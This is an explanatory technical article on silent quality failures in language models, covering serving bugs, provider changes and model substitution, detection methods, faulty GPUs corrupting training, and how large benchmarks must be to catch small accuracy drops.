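Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and tried the new version on a small group of users. None of this caught the decline that users were reporting. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a wrong token in the middle of an answer may not change a benchmark score.

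The evaluations were also too noisy to detect small drops in accuracy reliably. If a model answers 80% of 500 test questions correctly, its score has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Sending 0.8% of requests to a faulty server that got every answer wrong would lower the expected score by only 0.64 points.

Testing in the wrong place may have mattered more. A test that sends its questions straight to a correctly configured server can't detect that the load balancer is sending customers' requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch errors like this.

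Users noticed the decline first, but their early complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them to that day's change in load balancing. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

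### Settings and a bug in Claude Code

Complaints about Claude rose again in spring 2026, but this time the causes were in products built around the models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes that affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork.

| Change | In force (2026) | Type | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Product setting | Faster answers that seemed less intelligent to users |
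| Old reasoning deleted from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Software bug | Forgetful, repetitive answers and odd choices of tools |
| New instruction to write briefly | 16 to 20 April | System prompt | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort deliberately and explained the trade-off in the product. Some users had found the high setting so slow that the program seemed frozen. Users could change the setting back, but most kept the new default.

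The deletion of old reasoning was a bug. When a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, it deleted reasoning at every later turn, so the model could continue a task without any record of why it had made its earlier changes. Code reviews, automated tests and internal use did not catch the bug. Two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce, one of them by suppressing it in most sessions.

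The brevity instruction limited final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline, and Anthropic found the 3% drop only when it used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines of the system prompt one at a time.

Anthropic reports that the problems affected neither the software that runs its models nor its API, through which other programs send requests to the models. A researcher who called Opus 4.6 through the API would therefore have avoided all three problems, but one who used the same model in Claude Code would not have. The 2025 faults were in model serving itself and also affected people who used the API directly.

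### Seventeen bugs in vLLM and SGLang

Anyone can inspect the code of vLLM and SGLang, so their bugs are better documented than those of commercial services. To test an automatic diagnosis tool, *Ekka* assembled 17 silent errors with known causes, seven from vLLM and ten from SGLang. These errors fall into four broad groups.

| Where the bug occurred | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a model across chips | 4 | vLLM wrongly divided the final layer of a model that ranks search results |
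| Number formats and precision | 4 | A running total in bf16 accumulated rounding errors |
| Attention | 4 | SGLang used the wrong window size for Gemma 3 |
| Other model code, weight loading and chip routines | 5 | SGLang loaded the final layer of Qwen3-VL incorrectly |

Seven of the reports describe lower accuracy, and four describe results that were inconsistent or differed from those of a reference program. Three describe garbage or garbled text, and the other three report incorrect output. A person would notice garbled text at once, but the serving program raised no error in any of these cases.

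The most damaging measured case involved Google's Gemma 3 in vLLM. Only some of the model's layers are supposed to use a sliding window, which limits each token to information from recent tokens. A bug made vLLM apply the window to every layer, and accuracy on the HellaSwag test fell by nearly 30%. In one example, the model had to add up a food order with a delivery fee and a tip. The reference program gave the correct total of $29, while vLLM gave $100 with equally orderly working. Developers spent months looking in the wrong places before they found the cause.

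All four bugs in the first group appeared only when a model was split across chips, so a test on a single chip would have missed them. Prompt templates can cause problems too. *Ekka* also traced a previously unexplained drop in Gemma 3's mathematics scores to vLLM leaving out the special token that marks the beginning of a text.

The 17 cases do not show how common each kind of bug is. The researchers chose errors they could reproduce on their own hardware, and left out some that needed very large models, particular chips or unusual combinations of simultaneous requests. Anthropic's top-k fault would have been a poor candidate for the collection because it depended on batch size and on neighbouring operations.

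### The same model from different hosts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, many companies can offer the model under the same name. An endpoint is a model served by one company with particular software and settings. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 endpoints for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B.

| Measurement | Lowest endpoint | Highest endpoint |
|---|---|---|
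| Combined quality score (0–100) | 73.8 | 78.6 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 41.5% | 51.0% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 80.5% | 86.2% |
| Longest input handled with at least 90% accuracy | 90,000 tokens | 130,000 tokens |

The paper's abstract gives a largest gap of 12.5 points, but the largest in the detailed results is 9.5, on the mathematics test AIME. AIME has only 30 problems, so chance could explain much of the difference between any two endpoints. The averages for groups of endpoints are more convincing. Six endpoints used either fp8, an 8-bit number format, or a faster version of the service. On average, they scored 9 points lower on AIME and 5.5 points lower on another mathematics test than 13 endpoints that used bf16. The two groups did not differ on simple tests of general knowledge.

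Gao and colleagues present this as a way to detect undisclosed changes of number format. But the names of the six services included labels such as "Turbo", "Fast" or "FP8", so their hosts had at least hinted at the change to customers. The results show that the two groups behave differently, but they are little evidence of how many hosts conceal such changes.

Token-selection settings also vary, usually without documentation. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) examined endpoints for two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. Of the 36 endpoints they could classify, six appeared to ignore the requested temperature, eight used 4-bit weights, and two added their own system prompts. An earlier study by the same team found that one model developer's own endpoint applied a penalty for reusing words. A researcher who asks for a temperature of zero may therefore get randomly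 sampled answers without knowing it.

The choice of software can also affect safety. In tests by Pape and colleagues, the share of harmful requests that succeeded against one reasoning model varied by 8.9 percentage points depending on which program served the model.

### Detecting a change from outside

Users of an API cannot inspect the weights, but they can check whether the model still behaves as before. Repeating a full benchmark every day is expensive. A cheaper method is to track log probabilities, which some APIs return on request. These are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour and recorded the log probabilities for the first token of each answer. Rounding makes these values fluctuate, so they compared averages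 over neighbouring 24-hour periods and counted only changes far outside an endpoint's normal variation.

In just over four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of observation. Thirty-four affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be especially stable. The researchers asked four companies about earlier cases. Two did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it made changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish new weights from new chips or software, so the figure does not show how often companies replaced a model or made it worse.

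Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a marketplace for such services, returned log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore developed a test that needs only text. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the first word of the answer. If the scores of the two tokens differ by $d$, and other tokens are negligible, the leading token has probability

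$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

at temperature $T$. In a perfect tie, $d = 0$ and each token appears half the time. If a small change in the model raises $d$ to 0.05, $p$ is only 51% at a temperature of 1, but 99.3% at a temperature of 0.01. At low temperatures, a tiny change in the model can therefore turn an even split into the same word nearly every time.

The researchers monitored 53 endpoints with this test for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One host, Together AI, had explained one of these changes in its public changelog. On 29 January 2026, the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many parameters. Programs that still requested the old model would have received answers from the new one.

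Checking whether an endpoint serves the advertised model is harder, because honest hosts use different settings. Mei and colleagues run the advertised model on their own computer and measure how surprising it finds each answer from the endpoint. For an answer with tokens $t = 1, \dots, L$, they calculate

$$z = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{L} (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{L} \sigma_t^2}},$$

where $s_t$ is the negative log probability of the actual token, and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance that $s_t$ would have if the advertised model had chosen the token. They first find the temperature that best fits all the answers together, which absorbs most differences in settings. Then they count the answers with $z$ above 3, which are probably too surprising to come from the advertised model.

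In simulations, hosts secretly answered 10% of requests with another model. With 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. It did worst when the substitute was the previous version of the same model, served by its developer, and almost never detected that substitution in long answers. In tests on 26 endpoints with ordinary settings, false alarms stayed below 7%. However, one endpoint openly added its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with long ones.

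Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, used a simpler test to find a similar problem. They asked models to make arbitrary choices, such as picking a number or a colour. Models differ in how often they pick each answer, so the researchers compared these frequencies with those from a trusted endpoint. An audit needed 250 requests and cost less than five cents, but some models failed it when only a setting had changed.

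The prompt also affects how easily users can detect a change. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested whether users could detect a 4-bit version of a small model served in place of the 16-bit one. If a share $\epsilon$ of answers comes from the 4-bit version, and a share $q$ of those looks unusual, the chance of seeing none of these unusual answers in $m$ requests is about $e^{-\epsilon q m}$. With a prompt that allowed many different answers, $q$ was 0.42, so if a tenth of the answers came from the 4-bit version, about 72 requests would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one unusual answer. With a more predictable prompt, $q$ was 0.06, just above the 5% of normal answers that looked unusual by chance.

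### What a model's name and a date leave open

A scientist who reports using "Claude Sonnet 4 on 31 August 2025" leaves it unclear how many requests went to the wrong server. Almost none would have through Vertex AI, but up to 16% might have through Anthropic's API in the worst hour. Because of sticky routing, one long conversation could have been affected almost entirely or not at all. "Claude Opus 4.6 on 1 April 2026" is just as ambiguous, because Claude Code had both a lower default effort and a bug that deleted reasoning that day, while the API had neither problem.

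An open-weight model's name does not identify the host, number format or token-selection settings. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, propose treating a hosted model as a service that depends on the model version, provider, interface, input length limit and time. They did not measure answer quality, but a limit on input length can affect research. For example, if a host cuts off the end of a long article, the model can't use the results reported there.

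Running the weights on one's own computer prevents unannounced changes by a host, but the version of the serving program can still affect the results. A paper that evaluated Gemma 3 with the faulty version of vLLM would have attributed the bug's effects to the model. Smaller differences between serving programs can also reverse a comparison between models. On a set of difficult science questions, Pape and colleagues found that Qwen3 4B scored 35.9% and a DeepSeek model 33.3% with the reference program. With another program, LMDeploy, the DeepSeek model scored 35.9% and Qwen3 4B 35.4%.

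A service may even run a different model from the one it names. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs" used in 187 research papers. These are unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. The researchers tested three of them in detail. On MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's API and about 37% through the resellers. Eleven of 24 endpoints failed a test designed to identify the model from its answers. Such tests can be wrong, and the researchers did not repeat the experiments in the 187 papers, so they can't say which published results are affected. Four of the services have since closed, so nobody can now test which models they were serving.

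## Faulty chips that compute wrong results without an error

A program without bugs can still give wrong results if the chip running it miscalculates. When the hardware gives no error signal, this is called silent data corruption. It is rare on any one chip, but large training runs use thousands of chips for weeks or months. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's estimate that it occurred every week or two during Gemini training. Meta blamed it for six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B, a count that includes only detected cases. More recently, Meta has also had the problem on AMD chips, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026).

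### Why memory protection misses arithmetic errors

Most large models are trained on graphics processors (GPUs), which protect their memory with error-correcting codes. When the chip stores a number, it also stores a few check bits calculated from it. When it reads the number back, it tests whether the number still matches its check bits. The usual codes can correct one changed bit and detect two.

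Suppose an arithmetic circuit adds 2 and 2 and gets 5. The memory stores 5, along with check bits that are correct for 5. Every later check of the stored number passes, because the number hasn't changed.

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, add that some communication paths have no such protection, and that the codes can fail when three or more bits change. Arithmetic faults often change several bits at once. In a detailed simulation of a GPU's circuits, *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) found that fewer than half of the bit-flip errors changed only one bit.

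The size of an error depends on which bit is wrong. In bf16, changing the last fraction bit of 1 gives 1.0078, which is no worse than ordinary rounding. Changing the highest exponent bit of 0.5 gives about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$.

### Ten restarts from one checkpoint

In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from the clusters of the Chinese technology company ByteDance. Ten had failed offline tests based on real training jobs, and the other 13 had disrupted jobs in progress.

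In one case, a GPU computed a wrong result while assigning tokens to the experts of a mixture-of-experts model. The program crashed a few lines later because two arrays had different sizes. The error message pointed to correct code, so the developers suspected a bug there.

In another case, the loss spiked. Engineers ran the job ten times from the same checkpoint. The first two runs spiked and the next two did not. Runs 5, 6, 8 and 9 spiked again, but at different steps from the earlier failures. A bug that depends on the data would normally appear at the same step each time. A race condition, such as the one Zhou and colleagues traced in another ByteDance run, can also cause intermittent failures, so the pattern suggested a hardware fault but did not prove it. The engineers stopped training and took the suspect machines offline to confirm that a GPU was defective.

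Engineers usually look for a software bug first, and often spend days or weeks on it. This is reasonable, since hardware accounted for only 12% of the silent training errors that Jiang and colleagues collected. Software bugs and faulty chips also cause much the same symptoms. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) note that a loss of NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation) can come from bad data, a bug or a faulty chip. In one case, finding the faulty machines took them more than eight hours of stress testing.

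### When the chips began to fail

A quarter of the defects that Zheng and colleagues studied appeared in tests before deployment, another quarter within the first two months of use, 10% within six months and 40% after about a year. The exact shares are uncertain because the sample was only 23 GPUs, with about nine in the last group. But they show that a chip can pass its tests at installation and become faulty later. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. Once a GPU started making errors, it usually made more of them over time.

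The faults also depended on the number format and the inputs. The researchers tested matrix multiplication on four of the GPUs in several number formats. Three GPUs gave wrong results in fp32 and three in the 64-bit format, but none did in bf16 or fp16. Some GPUs failed only when the inputs were in a certain range. The faulty GPUs' temperatures, clock speeds and memory error counts were no different from those of healthy GPUs.

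Some GPUs gave a wrong result every time the researchers repeated the calculation that had failed, but the rarest fault appeared about once in 100 million repetitions. A stress test of fixed length can easily miss a fault that rare.

### Finding a faulty chip by exact replay

Zheng and colleagues therefore built SDCHunter, a system that repeats the failed part of a training job with the same model, checkpoint and data. This works only if training is deterministic, meaning healthy chips produce bitwise identical results each time. The team fixed the random seeds, the order of addition and the order in which chips exchange results. Data order and dropout can still be random, as long as the program can reproduce the random choices.

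After a suspicious event, SDCHunter divides the cluster into two halves and gives both the same data. It compares short fingerprints of the numbers that pass between successive parts of the model. If the fingerprints differ, a third set of machines can show which half is wrong. Engineers then remove the suspect group and resume training, usually within an hour. SDCHunter repeats the calculation offline on the suspect group and on a healthy one, comparing intermediate results until it finds the first difference and the GPU that produced it.

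By the time the paper appeared, SDCHunter had identified 40 defective GPUs. Zheng and colleagues report that it detected every confirmed case, but this result is partly circular because SDCHunter helped confirm those cases. When they introduced artificial faults, it found 91% of them. Its main limitation is that it starts only after something looks wrong, so it can't find a fault that nobody suspects.

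With deterministic training, ByteDance's time per training step differed by less than 0.01% from that of ordinary training, and the time spent on debugging fell by 70%. Batch-invariant modes slow servers down much more because a server's batches keep changing. A training run can fix its batch sizes in advance, so its software only has to add numbers in the same order every time.

The result may not apply to every team, since ByteDance wrote its own deterministic versions of some operations. *DASH* (2026) reports that the gradient calculation for attention, one of the most demanding steps, is slower when made deterministic. Better scheduling made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times as fast as before.

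### Checking a multiplication with a checksum

Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, describe another ByteDance system, Aegis, which looks for errors while training continues normally. One of its methods uses an old rule of matrix algebra:

$$(AB)\mathbf{1} = A(B\mathbf{1})$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, and multiplying a matrix by it adds up each row. The rule therefore gives two ways to find the row sums of $AB$. For example, let

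$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad AB = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The row sums of $AB$ are 41 and 93. Multiplying $A$ by the row sums of $B$, which are 11 and 15, gives the same results, $1 \times 11 + 2 \times 15 = 41$ and $3 \times 11 + 4 \times 15 = 93$. If a faulty chip computes 54 instead of 50 in the second row of $AB$, that row adds up to 97 instead of 93, which reveals the error. For two matrices with $n$ rows and columns, the full product takes about $n^3$ multiplications but the check takes only about $n^2$, so it adds relatively little computation when the matrices are large.

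The two sums match exactly only if the computer does not round. Between 512 and 1,024, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 4 apart, so rounding can change each result by up to 2. In a row of 4,096 such results, these errors typically add up to about 74. If a fault changes one result by 50, the resulting checksum mismatch could therefore be due to rounding alone. Ma and colleagues also found that a standard checksum test in bf16 raised false alarms on healthy machines.

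Lei and colleagues avoided this problem with Aegis, which computes the checksum before the result is rounded to bf16. This is possible because a GPU multiplying bf16 matrices usually adds up the products in fp32 and rounds only at the end. In a test with small artificial errors, the fp32 checksum detected 98% of them and the bf16 checksum none. The bf16 checksum detected errors as reliably only when they were about 10,000 times larger. Many teams could not easily copy this method because most matrix multiplications run in manufacturers' closed libraries, as *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) points out.

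Aegis also compares results that training programs already compute twice. To save memory, these programs often discard intermediate results and recompute them when calculating the gradients. On a healthy chip, both versions are bitwise identical, so any difference indicates an error. The comparison would not detect a fault that produced exactly the same error both times.

### Eighteen incidents in 35 million GPU-hours

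Aegis identified 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs over 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance. Only three caused an obvious failure, such as a NaN loss. The other 15 triggered no alert in the training software. Comparing repeated work revealed 12 incidents, and checksums and related warnings revealed the other six.

This is about one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days, which is close to Google's estimate. Incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to five in the second as ByteDance removed faulty GPUs.

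Aegis slowed training by 0.86%. To limit the slowdown, it used checksums on only a sample of the calculations, so its count may be too low. Checking all of them added up to 2.6% overhead in separate tests. Other checks found one more faulty GPU, whose error occurred in a part of the program that Aegis did not cover.

All 18 incidents came from lasting defects, not one-off events such as cosmic rays, but they were still hard to reproduce. On one faulty GPU, the researchers trained a small language model 50 times, and the loss was wrong in only one run. Another GPU passed every offline test after a restart, then failed again a month later. One fault was in memory and changed a single bit, an error that the error-correcting code should have fixed.

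### How many faulty chips standard tests miss

The two ByteDance papers seem to give conflicting figures for how many defective GPUs standard tests miss. Zheng and colleagues report more than 60%. Lei and colleagues write that offline diagnostic tools find about 70%, which would leave only about 30% undetected.

Zheng and colleagues ran three kinds of offline test on confirmed defective GPUs, and the tests found 20%, 30% and 37.5% of them. Lei and colleagues took the 70% figure from Wan and colleagues, who give it in one sentence about NVIDIA's diagnostic tool, without saying how many GPUs they tested or how they knew which ones were faulty.

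In their own experiment, Lei and colleagues ran the manufacturer's tests on eight faulty machines and detected only two. This 75% miss rate is much closer to the result of Zheng and colleagues. But all eight machines had passed strict offline tests before they entered service, so the sample already excluded the faults that are easiest to detect.

This could explain the whole difference. Suppose 100 GPUs are faulty and a first test finds 70. If the same test later finds a quarter of the remaining 30, it misses about 22 of them, or 75%. Both figures would then be correct, because the test misses 30% of all faulty GPUs but 75% of those that reach a training job. The higher miss rate matters more to a team whose model is already training, though it is a rough figure based on small samples at a single company.

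### When training absorbs the damage

Ma and colleagues borrowed 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent data corruption. They trained the same model on each faulty machine and on a healthy one, using deterministic software, so any difference had to come from the hardware. In a single step, the faults changed the gradient by at most 5.1% of its size.

They then trained models with about eight billion parameters for 2,500 steps. The loss curves from the faulty machines looked the same as the healthy machine's, but the weights drifted steadily away from the healthy machine's weights. The drift was similarly fast on most of the faulty machines, although some made far more errors than others. The faults apparently only started the drift, and training amplified it, as it did when Summers and Dinneen changed a single bit in a network's starting weights.

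A rare fault can therefore have much the same effect as a new seed. The researchers also fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral-7B, on six question sets. The table shows some of the results for CosmosQA, a reading test. The error rates come from a separate experiment.

| Machine | Wrong values in attention calculations | Accuracy | Answers that differ from the healthy machine's |
|---|---|---|---|
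| Healthy | None | 90.8% | – |
| Healthy, with another data order | None | 89.5% | 6.7% |
| Faulty machine 11 | About 3 in 100 | 90.6% | 4.5% |
| Faulty machine 8 | About 3 in a billion | 89.8% | 6.2% |
| Faulty machine 6 | About 2 in a billion | 0% | 100% |

Machine 6 made very few errors, but one caused a loss spike near the end of fine-tuning, and the model had no time to recover. Models on other machines had spikes in the middle of fine-tuning and ended with normal accuracy. Ma and colleagues conclude that faults changed no more answers than a new data order did. This is true for most of the tests, but on ScienceQA one faulty machine changed 21.5% of answers, while the new order changed 14.6%.

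Real faults appear at unpredictable times and places, so researchers also create artificial ones, a method called fault injection. Altenbernd and colleagues, at the Technical University of Berlin, changed single bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while training small language models. Only changes to exponent bits had a measurable effect on the loss. Errors in the gradient calculation did much more harm than errors in the model's predictions, because gradients directly determine how the weights change.

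The frequency of the errors was also important. In one experiment, the researchers repeatedly changed the same exponent bit in one part of the gradient calculation:

| Training steps with a fault | Loss after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

Training had time to recover when faults were far apart. The researchers acknowledge that these fault rates are far higher than in real clusters. They also used only one GPU.

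Gradient clipping prevented most of the severe damage, but if one error makes the gradient norm infinite, clipping shrinks the whole step's gradient to zero. In a large run, one faulty chip could therefore waste that step's work on thousands of working chips.

The size of a loss spike is a poor guide to lasting damage. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected errors into different parts of two small models. Many of the largest immediate jumps in the loss faded as training continued. Errors in the queries and keys, which determine how strongly the model weighs one token when processing another, barely moved the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end. Xia and colleagues corrupted 100,000 values at a time, which may explain why they found lasting damage from errors injected into the model's predictions while Altenbernd and colleagues found little.

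Altenbernd and colleagues also tested a simple remedy, which repeats the latest training step whenever the size of the weight updates suddenly jumps. In runs of 10,000 steps, faults raised the final loss of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 3.26 to 3.34. With the remedy, the final loss was again 3.26, and training took only about 1% longer. But the researchers switched off the faults during repeated steps, and a chip with a lasting defect might make the same error again.

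## Which tests catch silent failures, and why ordinary monitoring misses them

Developers usually check a new version of a model by running a benchmark and comparing the score with the old version's. This check easily misses small drops, because scores also vary by chance.

### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a model can answer a share $p$ of all possible questions correctly, and a test draws $n$ of them at random. The variance of the score is then $p(1-p)/n$. If two versions with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ each answer a separate sample of $n$ questions, the variances add up. The difference between the scores has a standard error of

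$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

A team that accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm reports a change only if the measured difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The measured difference varies around the true drop $\delta$. To cross the threshold in 80% of tests, $\delta$ must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. Setting $\delta = 2.8 \times SE$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{2.8^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{\delta^2}.$$

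Detecting a drop in accuracy from 80% to 79% takes about 25,600 questions per version. A fault that ruins 0.8% of requests, the share that Anthropic first misrouted in August 2025, lowers an accuracy of 80% by at most 0.64 points. Detecting a drop of that size takes about 62,000 questions per version. HellaSwag, the largest test in Meta's comparison of ten identically trained models, has only 10,042 questions.

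The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong. Allowing for this tripled the standard error, making the test about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing in which typical evaluation programs reported standard errors 40–60% too small. If so, a test needs about three to six times as many questions as the reported standard errors suggest.

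### Asking both versions the same questions

Much of the noise comes from which questions happen to be in the sample. If both versions answer the same questions, a hard set lowers both scores and the effect largely cancels. Only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong then carry information about a change. Let $f$ be the share of such questions, or flips. The standard error of the difference is at most $\sqrt{f/n}$, so

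$$n \approx \frac{2.8^2 f}{\delta^2}.$$

| Test design | Questions to detect a 1-point drop | Questions to detect a 0.64-point drop |
|---|---|---|
| Separate samples, 80% accuracy | 25,600 | 62,000 |
| Same questions, 10% flips | 7,800 | 19,100 |
| Same questions, 5% flips | 3,900 | 9,600 |
| Same questions, 2% flips | 1,600 | 3,800 |

In the best case, the fault ruins 0.8% of requests and nothing else changes. Only 0.64% of the questions then change result, and about 1,200 questions are enough to detect the fault.

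*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends a version of McNemar's test, a 1947 method that compares how many questions only the old version gets right with how many only the new version gets right. Suppose both versions answer the same 5,000 questions, and only the old version is right on 120 while only the new version is right on 80. Accuracy has dropped by 0.8 points. If the versions were equally good, each of those 200 questions would be equally likely to favor either one, and the probability of 120 or more favoring the old version would be about 0.3%. Someone who saw only the two scores, both near 80%, would calculate a standard error of 0.8 points for the difference and dismiss the drop as noise.

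Kübler and colleagues applied the test to a version of Llama-3.1 8B that used fewer digits for part of its attention calculation. Its accuracy fell by 0.79 points, with a p-value of 0.000017. They could also detect drops of 0.3 points. To reduce computation, they suggest leaving out questions whose answers rarely flip, which shortened one large benchmark by almost half. This makes sense when testing for the effects of rounding, which mostly affects questions where the model is nearly undecided, but it is riskier when testing for bugs, because a misrouted request can also spoil the answer to an easy question.

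Rounding alone flips some answers, even when nobody has changed the model. Batch-invariant serving removes the flips caused by changing batches, so regression tests become repeatable and can be smaller. If the server is fully deterministic, a single different answer proves that something has changed, but not that the model has become worse.

At higher temperatures, a team can have each version answer every question several times. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, going from one answer to ten reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so can make scores vary more between questions. The model may start to always get right a question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always get wrong one it used to get right 40% of the time.

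None of this is possible if a team keeps only the total scores. In *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026) compared 4-bit and 16-bit versions of four models on four benchmarks, using 500 questions for each comparison. The largest of the 16 differences was 3.2 points. The smallest difference such a test can reliably detect is about 4.0 points if 10% of answers flip between right and wrong, and 2.8 points if 5% do. They could not tell which figure applied because they had not saved the individual results. On one benchmark, rewording the prompt template moved scores by 2 to 10 points, although they tested each template on only 50 questions.

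A test that finds no significant drop in quality doesn't show that two versions are equally good, because the test may have been too small to detect a drop. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) sets the smallest loss that matters in advance, at 0.3 rating points, and calls two versions equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference in ratings lies within that limit. The study also tested the method on two deliberately damaged versions whose losses an earlier experiment had measured. The method detected both losses and ranked them correctly. The losses were about twice as large as in the earlier experiment, which the study attributes to random sampling of answers and the addition of multi-step problems.

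### How the test machine changes the score

Benchmarks for agents, which write and run programs to complete a task, have another source of noise, because the test machine's memory and processing power can affect whether the agent succeeds. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The company changed only the resource limits and kept the Claude model, the tasks and the agent software the same.

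Under the strictest setting, the system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources, and 5.8% of attempts failed because of infrastructure errors. With three times the resources, these errors fell to 2.1%, but the success rate hardly changed, since most of the interrupted attempts would have failed anyway. With no limit, errors fell to 0.5% and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher than under the strictest setting, because the extra resources let the agent use methods that had been impossible before. In one statistics task, some models began by installing large software packages and ran out of memory before writing any code.

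The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix bugs in existing software. Five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of differences below 3 points on agent leaderboards unless the test configurations match. It has also noticed that success rates vary with the time of day, but has not measured this.

Agent scores vary even on fixed hardware. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they chose, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero.

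Benchmark tasks can also be faulty. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports defects in 28 of the 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks. Correcting them raised scores by up to 12 points but left the ranking of 19 agents almost unchanged, so the corrected benchmark is fine for comparing agents. But a team that tested its old model on version 2.0 and its new one on version 2.1 could miss a serious fault, because the easier test would hide the drop in performance. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

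### Rules learned from healthy training runs

Monitoring the loss during training has similar problems. Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 silent training errors and tested three ordinary monitors on them, which looked for sudden spikes, lack of progress and statistical anomalies. Together the monitors caught two errors, both extreme cases in which the model had stopped learning. The anomaly monitor also raised many alarms in healthy runs, partly because the loss falls so quickly at the start. Developers can also overlook an obvious signal. The loss of BloombergGPT, a language model for finance, stayed flat for seven days before its developers noticed.

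TrainCheck, the tool that Jiang and colleagues built, checks training invariants instead. These are rules that must hold at every step of a correct run. The tool finds them in four stages:

1. It runs example programs that are known to work, and records their function calls and short fingerprints of their weights.
2. It proposes rules from a set of templates, such as "these two values are always equal" or "this operation always happens during that one".
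3. It looks for a condition that separates the cases where a rule holds from those where it fails, and drops the rule if it finds none.
4. It checks the remaining rules while the real training job runs.

TrainCheck needs the condition to catch errors like the one in BLOOM. In the example runs, the rule that a weight is equal on different chips failed 38 times for every time it held, because most weights are split between chips. A tool that kept only rules with few exceptions would have discarded it. TrainCheck found that the rule always holds for weights not marked as split, which include the LayerNorm weights. It inferred this from a run on two chips, although BLOOM trained on 384. When the researchers reproduced the bug, faulty clipping began in step 2 and TrainCheck raised an alarm in step 3.

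TrainCheck caught 18 of the 20 errors within one training step of their cause and identified the exact cause of ten. One of the errors affected Pixtral, a model that processes images and text. The program that prepared its inputs returned only the first item of every batch, so most of the training data never reached the model. TrainCheck detected that the program's input and output had different sizes.

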